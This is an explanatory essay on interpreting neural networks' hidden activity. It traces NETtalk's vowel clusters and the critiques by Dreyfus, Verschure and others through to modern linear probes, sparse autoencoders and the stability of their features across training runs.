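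The vowel of "women" does not fit the third row, because it is a central vowel and should not load on a frontness factor. The baseline for the 68% is 30%, because ten variables have ten components and the three largest always account for at least that much of the variance.

Finally, Rosenberg compared the factors with a phonetics textbook's standard values for each vowel's tongue position and height, using linear regression to predict these values from the three loadings. Both predictions correlated with the textbook values at *r* = 0.96.

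The correlation of *r* = 0.96 is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because each regression fits four adjustable numbers to only ten vowels. Three columns of random numbers would on average account for a third of the variance in ten values. The loadings accounted for 92% of it, which random loadings would do only about once in a thousand tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But the same ten vowels were used both to fit the equation and to judge it, and the tree had already suggested position and height from the same activity. Leaving out one vowel at a time and predicting it from the other nine would have been a harder test. English has few simple vowels to add, so more evidence would have to come from more networks.

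Ten vowels are enough to support the claim that their arrangement in this network resembles the phoneticians' chart, but too few to establish that the network has exactly two dimensions for vowels or that an eleventh would land in the right place. They also can't be used to determine where the resemblance came from. Rosenberg found much of it already in English spelling, since similar vowels tend to share letters.

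The network's mistakes offered a further check, because if nearby vowels have similar hidden patterns, the network should confuse them more often than distant ones. It tended to do so, and it rarely mistook vowels for consonants. Rosenberg repeated the factor analysis and regression on the errors and found correlations of 0.87 for position and 0.85 for height. The network got nine sounds in ten right, so there were few errors to analyse, and both correlations narrowly missed statistical significance.

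### Distances the network does not use

Seven years later, results from a larger descendant of NETtalk gave reasons to distrust the trees. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria (1994) trained a network with 300 hidden units on 2,998 one-syllable words. The network pronounced all of them correctly, including the exceptions, and scored 98.8% on a standard set of 166 made-up words.

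A tree of average hidden-unit activity for 65 letter-to-sound pairs grouped vowels together and consonants together, much as it had in 1987. A tree of individual words, however, grouped "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the network gave each word its correct vowel. A reader of that tree would have predicted the wrong pronunciation for "give" and "pint".

Each output unit multiplies the hidden activities by its own weights rather than using straight-line distance, so it can ignore a large difference between two patterns and respond to a small one. The patterns for "give" and "gibe" can be close together but on opposite sides of a boundary between outputs. The distances in the tree of averages also varied little, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and Bullinaria remarked that clustering makes little sense when all the distances are so similar.

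Another method is to look for a direction in the activity space that separates two groups of words, such as those with a long *i* and those with a short one. Bullinaria tried this on 160 points using discriminant analysis, a standard method, and the groups separated perfectly. Randomly assigned groups also separated perfectly, because when there are fewer points than dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups, whether or not the network treats them differently. With all 511 training examples of the two vowels, the true groups separated far better than random ones, but the direction still failed to classify new made-up words that the network pronounced correctly.

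Bullinaria's remedy was to take the directions from the network's weights. The weights from the hidden layer to the output unit for a sound define a direction, and projecting a pattern onto it gives that unit's total input, apart from the threshold. A word's position on the resulting map therefore has to match the network's output. Exceptions and rare spellings tended to lie near the boundaries, where damage to the network would change its output for them first. The method works well for a network with one hidden layer, but in a network with dozens of layers, most hidden units have no direct connection to a labelled output.

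### Linear probes and the sounds of words

Researchers who study language models now use linear probes, which are closely related to discriminant analysis. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the method with a model that has only three neurons, as most people now call hidden units. If the model's average activity while processing text about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35), the line from the origin to that point is a candidate direction for "cat". A new pattern's score is found by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The pattern (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.67 and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15, so the first is more cat-like.

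In practice, researchers usually train the direction on labelled examples instead of taking a plain average. The probe then works like one of NETtalk's units, with the direction as its weights, and its output between 0 and 1 is the estimated probability that the label applies. Training changes only the probe and leaves the model's weights fixed. Because a large model has thousands of dimensions, a probe can separate even random groups like Bullinaria's in its training examples. Success on those examples therefore shows almost nothing unless the probe also succeeds on new ones or beats a control that contains no real information.

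*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo, 2025), probably the nearest modern counterpart to the study of NETtalk's vowels, included a control of this kind. It examined a small version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2, with about a billion weights. The model learned only from text, yet it can produce rhymes. It first converts each word into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the word's embedding. McLaughlin and colleagues trained a probe to identify, from a word's embedding, which of 44 English speech sounds the word contains. The probe got the sounds right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% for the same kind of probe trained on random embeddings.

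A probe can reach 42% by memorising or by guessing common sounds. Accuracy above that requires information from the embeddings, but that information could be about spelling. A probe that detected only which letters a word contains would recover many of its sounds, just as NETtalk without hidden units got 82% of them right.

*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for rhyme that reduces this problem. The probe receives the hidden activity for a pair of words and decides whether they rhyme. The 200 rhyming pairs all differ in their last three letters, like "night" and "kite", so matching the endings letter by letter would not find the rhymes. Pairs such as "procrastination" and "verification" are excluded.

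McLaughlin and colleagues had other evidence that the model used more than spelling. To find the component that mattered most when the model was asked for rhymes, they ran the model on two words, such as "clean" and "track", copied the activity of one component from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved between the rhymes "keen" and "back". One attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another, scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. The next best scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002. When they translated this head's output into the words it favoured, the list for "plush" included an Arabic token for the sound *sh*, and the list for "clean" included a Hindi one for *een*. Those scripts share no letters with English, so similar spelling can't account for these tokens.

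They also altered the embeddings directly. Each row of the probe is a direction for one speech sound. They subtracted the direction for the vowel of "leet" from that word's embedding and added the direction for the vowel of "bet". When the change was large enough, the model's suggested rhymes tended to switch to words with the new vowel.

McLaughlin and colleagues found an arrangement of vowels similar to Rosenberg's. They took the head's output for 5,742 words, found its principal components (the directions of greatest variance, as in the first step of factor analysis), and plotted the directions for speech sounds along these components. Front vowels lay on one side, central vowels near the middle, and back vowels on the other side. Within each class, the vowels ran in order from close to open, which corresponds to tongue height. Voiced consonants differed from their voiceless partners in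 a consistent way. Some vowels were out of place, including the vowel of "bit", and the researchers suspected that this reflected how often those vowels occur in diphthongs.

It is striking that a text model has anything like a vowel chart, but the picture has some of the weaknesses of the 1987 one. There are few vowels, and the researchers plotted the consonants on the components where phonetic information was least noisy. Text also contains information about sound, even though the model's training included no audio. Poems rhyme, people misspell words the way they sound, and the web has many pronunciation guides. Llama had to learn whatever it knows about sounds from text like this, whereas NETtalk's teacher supplied the correct sound for every letter.

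### Dictionaries and single neurons

A probe finds only what its labels name. To look for features that nobody has thought of, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from the activity itself. It rewrites each activity pattern *h* as a sum of dictionary entries:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction for entry *k*, $a_k$ is how strongly the entry is active, and *b* is a constant pattern. Training reduces the difference between the two sides while keeping nearly all the $a_k$ at zero for any one input. The dictionary can have many more entries than the model has units.

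Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of why this might help. If neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", no single neuron has a specific meaning. A dictionary with the entries (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) would recover the three concepts. The pattern (0.9, 0.9, 0), for instance, is 0.9 times the entry for "cat".

The dictionary's entries don't come with names. To name an entry, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and proposes what they have in common. This is similar to the naming procedure that the Dreyfus brothers described, and the name needs the same check. It should predict the entry's activity on text that wasn't used to choose the name.

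In October 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a single-layer language model, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Some of the names given to features proved inaccurate on closer study. A feature that seemed to stand for God could also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring or unrelated text, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, and different teams' dictionaries of features for the same model differed. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described the method as a valuable tool and reported work on a new variant.

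Recent work has also returned to single units, which looked unpromising in NETtalk. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in language models by the text that activates them and by what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function (a neuron whose activity can be positive or negative has two poles). In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls this result important but cautions that the difference between it and an older figure of 1.7% can't be read as progress, because the two figures measure different things. If the estimate holds up, NETtalk's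 units may have had mixed roles partly because the network was small, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg's observations of 80 units would be a poor guide to networks with millions.

### Activity turned into text

The newest tools describe hidden-unit activity in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of an activity pattern, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original, so a good description has to carry most of the information in the pattern.

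They scored the reconstruction on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average pattern every time and 1 means a perfect copy. The reconstruction scored 0.3 to 0.4 after a warm-up in which the pair learned from ordinary summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle settle on a private code that used English words. The warm-up and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

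One of their tests again concerned rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and looked at its activity before it wrote the second line. The description of that activity mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. They then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", converted both versions back into activity patterns, and added the difference to the model's own activity. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled. The description had identified something that influenced the output, but a tool that succeeds half the time leaves considerable room for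 error when nobody can check the answer.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor their hidden activity directly.

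## Whether the pattern comes from the data or the method

In Rosenberg's version of NETtalk, the hidden activity patterns for vowels were arranged much as vowels are on a phonetician's chart. This arrangement may have originated in the network, but it may also have been present already in English spelling or been imposed by the correct answers used in training. The researchers may even have produced it when they sorted and averaged the activity patterns.

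### Vowels that share letters

After finding the vowel pattern in the hidden layer, Rosenberg went back to the 20,000-word dictionary and counted how often each of the ten vowels corresponds to each letter. The network played no part in this count. These are the percentages for seven of the vowels:

| Vowel | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beat" | 0.0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
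| "bit" | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| "bat" | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "father" | 32.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "caught" | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "book" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| "boot" | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 |

Adding up the smaller percentage in each column gives a simple measure of how much two rows overlap. By that measure, the vowels of "boot" and "book" share 96% of their spellings, those of "father" and "caught" 90%, and those of "beat" and "bit" 46%, but those of "beat" and "boot" share only 4%. Front vowels tend to share letters with each other, as do back vowels. The overlaps reflect tongue height less clearly. The vowels of "father" (low) and "boot" (high) are both back vowels, and they share 46% of their spellings, as much as those of "beat" and "bit".

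Rosenberg put the full table through the same factor analysis and regression he had used on the hidden activity. The spelling counts predicted the textbook values for tongue position with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the hidden units. For height, the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.96 for the hidden units. The regression had four predictors and only ten vowels, so random numbers would have accounted for 44% of the variance on average. The spelling counts accounted for 62% of the variance in height, which random numbers would match more than one time in five.

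The front-to-back order of the vowels is therefore no evidence that NETtalk discovered anything beyond which letters go with which sounds, but vowel height might be. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height takes information from several letters at once. If so, a network that saw only one letter at a time should have trouble predicting it, which would be worth testing. For now, the case for height rests on the gap between 0.96 and 0.79 in a sample of ten vowels, which is suggestive at best.

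A network can produce the spelling pattern with very little processing. If the hidden layer only copied the middle letter of the window, with one unit for each letter, the average activity for each vowel would be its row in the table, and a cluster analysis would put "boot" next to "book". Even random weights should give a blurred version of this, because windows with the same middle letter would still produce somewhat similar activity, and averaging over many words would remove much of the variation due to the other six letters. Rosenberg did not report running the analysis on NETtalk before training, which would have shown how much of the pattern was present without learning.

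Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argued that cluster trees of hidden activity, including NETtalk's, mainly reflect the statistics of the training data. The evidence came from another network, which Jeffrey Elman had trained to predict the next word in English sentences. Its hidden activity grouped words into grammatical and semantic categories. Finch and Chater then obtained very similar groups, some better than Elman's, without a network. They counted which words appeared one or two places before and after each common word in a large collection of posts from electronic discussion groups, then clustered the words by those counts.

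Thornton was right that such a tree is poor evidence that the network achieved anything. But a true theory of English would also have to fit the statistics of English, so finding a regularity in the data doesn't count against a network that has learned it. The useful comparison is between the hidden layer and the raw input. Any structure that is in the hidden layer but not in simple counts of the input can be attributed to the network. For NETtalk's vowels, that includes some of the height dimension and none of the position dimension.

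Another way to study the influence of the data is to change it while keeping the network's design. Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1989), in *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, trained a close copy of NETtalk on a transcript of English-speaking first-graders and, separately, on 918 words of Spanish spoken by two parents to a child. Both networks separated vowels from consonants, but the trees differed below that split. In English, the vowels grouped by letter and the consonants were less clearly organised. The sounds of *t*, for example, formed their own group. In Spanish, many consonants fell into phonetic classes such as nasals and voiced velars (sounds like /g/, made at the back of the mouth).

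Tenorio and his co-workers concluded that their results depended heavily on the statistics of the input. Spanish letters correspond to sounds far more consistently than English ones do. But the researchers had produced the Spanish transcript by rule, while the English one contained the children's own errors and elisions, so the contrast is partly between clean and messy data. Both networks used the same articulatory output code, so the code can't explain the differences between their trees, though it could explain the split that both trees share.

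### What the output code contributed

Paul Verschure, who worked on artificial intelligence at the University of Zurich, examined that possibility for the original NETtalk in *Taking Connectionism Seriously* (1992). He counted how often each articulatory feature occurred in the target codes for vowels and for consonants. Only eight of the 24 features occurred in both, and each of those occurred far more often in one than in the other. "Unvoiced", for instance, occurred in the codes of twelve consonants and one vowel. The features that made up about 95% of the coding for vowels made up about 5% of the coding for consonants, and vice versa.

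The distances between the target codes show how strongly those codes pushed the network to treat vowels and consonants differently. The code for the vowel in "beat" had three features switched on (front, high and tensed), and the code for the vowel in "bit" had two of these (front and high). They differ in one unit, so the distance between them is 1. The code for /t/ (stop, alveolar and unvoiced) shares no features with the code for the vowel in "beat", so those two differ in six units, a distance of about 2.4.

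Verschure called the usual interpretation of NETtalk circular. In his account, the designers first describe the task in symbols, here letters and phonetic features, and translate these into patterns of activity. The network learns to separate patterns that differ and to group those that are alike. The designers then describe the hidden layer's groups in terms of the original symbols and conclude that the network has discovered the distinction between vowels and consonants. In a longer treatment, *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure used the same argument to explain why NETtalk networks with different starting weights had produced similar groups. He argued that they all had the same targets, which forced them into the same arrangement.

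Verschure contrasted NETtalk with a network that Gorman and Sejnowski had trained to tell the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. It had 24 hidden units and reached 99.8% accuracy. Its input was the spectrum of the echo, which nobody had divided into symbols beforehand. Gorman and Sejnowski had hoped to label the hidden units but could not, because single units encoded several features, and even several strategies, at once. Verschure took this as confirmation that a network contains readable symbols only when its designers have put them there. This is only one comparison, though, and the tasks differ in many ways. The sonar network also had labelled outputs, one for rock and one for cylinder, so training a network on symbolic answers is evidently not enough to make its hidden units readable.

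Rosenberg's version of NETtalk is a more direct test because it used one output unit per sound, which put every pair of targets the same distance apart, about 1.4. If the articulatory code had caused the vowel pattern, this network should not have shown it, but it did.

Verschure's count is a good reason to give little weight to the split between vowels and consonants in the original network. But he was wrong to go further and claim that the designers completely determine the regularities in the hidden layer, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose the code for each sound but not the letters English uses for it.

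One could still credit the pattern to the teacher, who supplied the correct sound for every letter. In 1992 Dreyfus argued more generally that whoever decides which examples are good supplies the intelligence in supervised training, and the network only captures it in the strengths of its connections. He was more hopeful about networks that learn from the results of their own actions, and cited a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing against itself.

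NETtalk's teacher was in effect the dictionary, which lists pronunciations word by word and so contains evidence for a theory of pronunciation without stating one. Rosenberg believed that nobody had described how similar vowels share letters. If so, nobody could have put that pattern into the training examples on purpose. Dreyfus was right that the network depended on people for its answers, but it could still find patterns in those answers that people hadn't noticed.

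### Sorting by the right answer

The remaining possible source of the pattern is the researchers' handling of the data. Each item in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's tree was the average hidden-unit activity for one pairing of a letter with a sound, so they had to know the correct pronunciation of every window before computing the averages. The tree could therefore show only how these pairings relate to one another.

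Sorting creates the items in the tree, but not the distances between them. Suppose a network has two hidden units and produces these patterns:

| Word | Sound of *c* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | /k/ | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "cot" | /k/ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "cell" | /s/ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "city" | /s/ | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both sounds have an average of (0.7, 0.4), so the two would merge at a distance of zero, and the tree would correctly suggest that the hidden layer does not distinguish between them.

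Dreyfus objected that the relations among NETtalk's activity patterns depended on the correct pronunciation as well as on the letter. This accurately describes the items in the published tree, but the researchers used the pronunciations only to sort activity that the letters had already determined.

Another reply is that NETtalk had to relate letters to sounds, so a theory of its domain must mention both, just as a theory of chess must mention moves as well as positions. The rule that *c* stands for /s/ before *e*, *i* or *y* mentions a pronunciation, but it can still be part of a theory of English spelling.

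Dreyfus could reply that the sound comes in only at the end of that rule, whereas every item in the tree includes it from the start. This is a fair complaint about the tree as evidence, and an experimenter could address it by sorting the windows for *c* by the letter that follows, then looking at words that break the rule, such as "soccer", where a *c* before *e* is pronounced /k/, and "facade", where a *c* before *a* is pronounced /s/. If some part of the hidden activity for "soccer" resembled that for "cell", the network would have a feature for spelling that was separate from pronunciation.

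Dreyfus's remark therefore does not show that NETtalk had no theory, because we should expect a theory of pronunciation to depend on pronunciation. The tree he was criticising does not show that NETtalk had a theory either.

### Scrambled labels and untrained networks

Researchers now have standard ways to check whether an analysis has created a pattern by itself. One is to keep the activity patterns as they are and shuffle their labels. For NETtalk, an experimenter would take all the windows for *c*, reassign the labels /k/ and /s/ at random in their original proportions, and measure the distance between the two new averages. Repeating this a thousand times would show how far apart the averages tend to be when the labels are random. Bullinaria ran a similar check and found that his method separated random groups of words as perfectly as real ones.

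In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution with their classifier, which used six simple measurements to predict which features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would reappear if they retrained the dictionary from scratch. The classifier scored about 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and repeated the whole procedure, the average score was 0.50, so the classifier had found a real relationship and was not just flexible enough to fit any labels.

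However, shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and things the experimenter didn't mean to measure. If a probe for vowel sounds really detects letters, it will still do much better on the true labels than on shuffled ones, because only the true labels go with particular letters. A higher score on the true labels therefore shows that the activity contains something related to them, but it doesn't show whether that something is sound or spelling, or whether training put it there.

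Researchers can test what training contributed by repeating the same analysis, with the same inputs, on an untrained network. Heap and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders in 2025, using language models with random weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dictionaries still contained features for which an automated procedure could write plausible explanations.

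Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal model and on a copy with random weights. An automated scorer then checked whether a written description of a feature could be used to pick out the text that activated the feature. The autoencoders trained on the random copy could still get high scores. A network with random weights still passes on information about which word it received, so a description such as "active on the word *the*" can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

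When the researchers trained several dictionaries on the random copy from different starting weights, hardly any features appeared in all of them, whereas many did for the trained model. This difference held over a wide range of standards for counting two features as the same. A good description is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature, and the evidence is stronger if the feature also appears across dictionaries.

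### Two dictionaries for one network

Even for a trained model, many features found by one sparse autoencoder are missing from another trained with different starting weights. Researchers test this by training both autoencoders on the same data from the same unchanged language model and comparing their dictionaries. They usually count two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Features that meet this threshold can be far from identical, but they are very unlikely to meet it by chance, because the cosine between two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions is typically about 0.035 in size.

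Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two dictionaries for Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, shared only about 30% of their features. This percentage depends heavily on the settings.

Gerasimov and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. In their main experiment they trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. A feature from one dictionary had a match in about 75% of the others on average. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also tried several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer:

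| How the autoencoder limits activity | Features active at once | Activity variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number of active features | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Fixed number of active features | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Fixed number of active features | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
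| Learned threshold for each feature | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The share of stable features ranges from 50% to 81% across the rows, all of which describe the same layer of the same network. Longer training made more features stable, but about 8% of those in the main setting were still unstable after training on ten billion words and word fragments.

Lim and colleagues found a wider range in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of two other dictionaries. With 64 features active at once, 64.2% were stable, compared with 55.7% at 128 and 3.4% at 256. The last figure was so low partly because most features in that setting were hardly ever active. Among the active ones, about 16% were stable.

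The features a dictionary finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries from small training runs on Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activity patterns. Its test was stricter, requiring features to pair off one to one and agree in both the input they detect and the direction they write. Only 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million patterns, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the dictionaries already reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference did. So a dictionary can reconstruct that activity well using features that another, similarly accurate dictionary lacks.

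A small change to the training procedure can have a large effect. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a slight penalty on large weights when training dictionaries for Pythia-70M. By a similarly strict test, the share of usable features common to different runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 features in one setting. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from having a smaller dictionary.

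### Why the features differ

If a feature fails to reappear, the second dictionary may still have captured the same activity in a different way. Take a three-dimensional part of the activity space, and suppose one dictionary describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might use these three:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

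The features in the second dictionary are also at right angles to one another and cover the same space as the first three. But the largest cosine between any of them and any of the first three is 0.67, so by the 0.7 standard the two dictionaries have no features in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one dictionary rarely matched those of another individually, but the region they covered together was much the same from run to run. The researchers then built artificial data with known features. Eighty of these pointed in various directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 were crowded into a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature from the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

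The artificial data show that crowding can cause instability, but they don't show that it causes all the instability in real models. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features took up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Finding such a large region again is a much weaker result than finding a single direction again.

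Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the reconstructed activity harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the written descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

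The most important features can be the least stable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models they studied, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 features reappeared in another dictionary, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

They traced this to a few enormous activity values in the middle layers of language models, which can make one direction account for nearly all the variance. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the dictionary has to rebuild the pattern (10, 0). It can use a single feature pointing along (1, 0) with strength 10. Or it can use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 8.33, because their second components cancel. Both solutions are exact, so training that limits only the number of active features can produce a different one each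 time. In the second solution, removing either feature leaves roughly (5, 6.7) or (5, −6.7). This error is large enough to make both features look very important, although another dictionary may contain neither.

Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features reappeared. In GPT-2, they also penalised the total strength of the active features, which favours the first solution because its total is 10 rather than 16.7. The share of top features that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the accuracy of the reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

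All these percentages measure the method for finding features, since GPT-2 had the same weights when 6.4% of its top features reappeared and when 94.9% did. Dreyfus demanded that networks with different starting weights detect the same features. The 30% figure for Llama-3-8B is not evidence that they don't, because it comes from only one network. The figure does matter when sparse autoencoders are used to compare two networks. If two dictionaries for a single network share 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between dictionaries for two different networks is no sign that the networks differ.

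## Whether networks trained from different starting weights agree

Dreyfus thought "the critical question" was whether networks trained on the same task from different starting weights would all detect the same higher-order features. NETtalk's builders had already tried a small version of this experiment, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from its result.

### Three NETtalks

When Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated their cluster analysis for three networks with different starting weights, they couldn't find units in different networks that had the same function. But the cluster trees showed the same hierarchies, "with some differences in the details". They concluded that the invariant properties of a network, and perhaps of a brain, belong to groups of cells rather than to single cells or synapses.

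This was weak evidence. They published only one of the trees and gave no measure of how well the others matched it. All three networks shared an output code, which was likely to make them separate vowels from consonants anyway. Agreement on the lower branches would be stronger evidence, but the differences in detail may have been in those branches.

A tree can also make two similar networks look different. Suppose that in one network /b/ is 0.50 from /p/ and 0.51 from /m/, while in another it is 0.51 from /p/ and 0.50 from /m/. If /p/ and /m/ are farther apart than 0.51 in both, cluster analysis pairs /b/ with /p/ in the first network and with /m/ in the second, although no distance differs by more than 0.01 between the networks.

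Dreyfus called the work on NETtalk the most thorough search for shared features. He wrote in his main text that it had found none, but he granted in note 46 that the relations among the activity patterns were consistent.

The two statements are consistent if "features" means what single units detect and "relations" means how whole activity patterns compare. But Dreyfus had said it would be enough if all the networks had abstracted equivalent invariances at some level of abstraction, and the matching trees may show that they did. The lack of matching units therefore couldn't settle his question, and his main text is more negative than his note justifies.

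### Units, directions and distances

A network with two hidden units illustrates why the level of comparison matters. Suppose its hidden units produce the patterns for four consonants shown in the second column. The other columns show the patterns after exchanging the two units, and after rotating the original patterns by 45° about the point (0.50, 0.50).

| Sound | Original | Units exchanged | Rotated |
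|---|---|---|---|
| /b/ | (0.79, 0.79) | (0.79, 0.79) | (0.50, 0.91) |
| /p/ | (0.79, 0.21) | (0.21, 0.79) | (0.91, 0.50) |
| /z/ | (0.21, 0.79) | (0.79, 0.21) | (0.09, 0.50) |
| /s/ | (0.21, 0.21) | (0.21, 0.21) | (0.50, 0.09) |

In the original network, unit 1 is active for stops (/b/ and /p/) and unit 2 for voiced sounds (/b/ and /z/). After the exchange, unit 1 detects voicing. After the rotation, unit 1 is most active for /p/, least active for /z/, and equally active for /b/ and /s/, so it detects neither feature. Someone who named the units would describe each network differently. But in all three, sounds that differ in one feature are 0.58 apart, and sounds that differ in both are 0.82 apart.

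The rotated network still has both features, but they now lie along directions that combine the units. Adding the two units' activities gives 1.41 for each stop and 0.59 for each of the other sounds. Subtracting unit 1's activity from unit 2's gives 0.41 for each voiced sound and −0.41 for each voiceless one. An output unit can do these sums because it multiplies each hidden activity by a weight and adds the results.

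A rotation, unlike an exchange of units, usually can't be exact for every input, because each unit applies its S-shaped curve to its own total. But two training runs could still produce patterns that are roughly rotated versions of each other, and a search for matching units would then find no matches.

The angle between a direction in one NETtalk and a direction in another is meaningless, because the first unit of one has no special connection with the first unit of the other. To compare directions, a researcher must first give both networks the same inputs and fit a map that predicts the activity of one from the activity of the other. The map can then carry over a single direction or a subspace, which is the set of patterns made by combining a few directions. Two networks could share the plane that contains stops and voicing without sharing any natural pair of axes in it, much as two dictionaries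 for one network can cover the same region with different features.

Linear maps between two networks' hidden units can fit too easily, as Bullinaria's separating directions did. Unless NETtalk's 79 average patterns happen to be linearly dependent, some linear map will send them exactly to any other 79 points, even random ones. To show that the networks agree, the map would therefore have to predict activity for windows that the researcher hadn't used to fit it.

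Dreyfus and Dreyfus observed that the family-tree network Geoffrey Hinton analysed developed recognisable features from only some starting weights. This is a good objection to the view that learning about kinship necessarily produces readable units. They added that Hinton had analysed cases in which such units appeared, and a reader who sees only those cases will overestimate how common they are.

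But the Dreyfus brothers don't say how often readable units appeared, and a network can represent a feature that no single unit makes obvious. In the rotated network above, no unit separates stops from the other sounds, but a sum of two units' activities separates them perfectly. The Dreyfus brothers' observation shows that a network can learn kinship without a unit for generation, but not whether every successful run represented generation in some weighted sum of activities.

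### Correlating two tables of distances

Distances between patterns can be compared directly across networks, without a map from one network to the other, even when the networks have different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, used these distances to express the similarity of two networks as a single number. They knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two cluster trees are, so they used the distances from which the trees are built.

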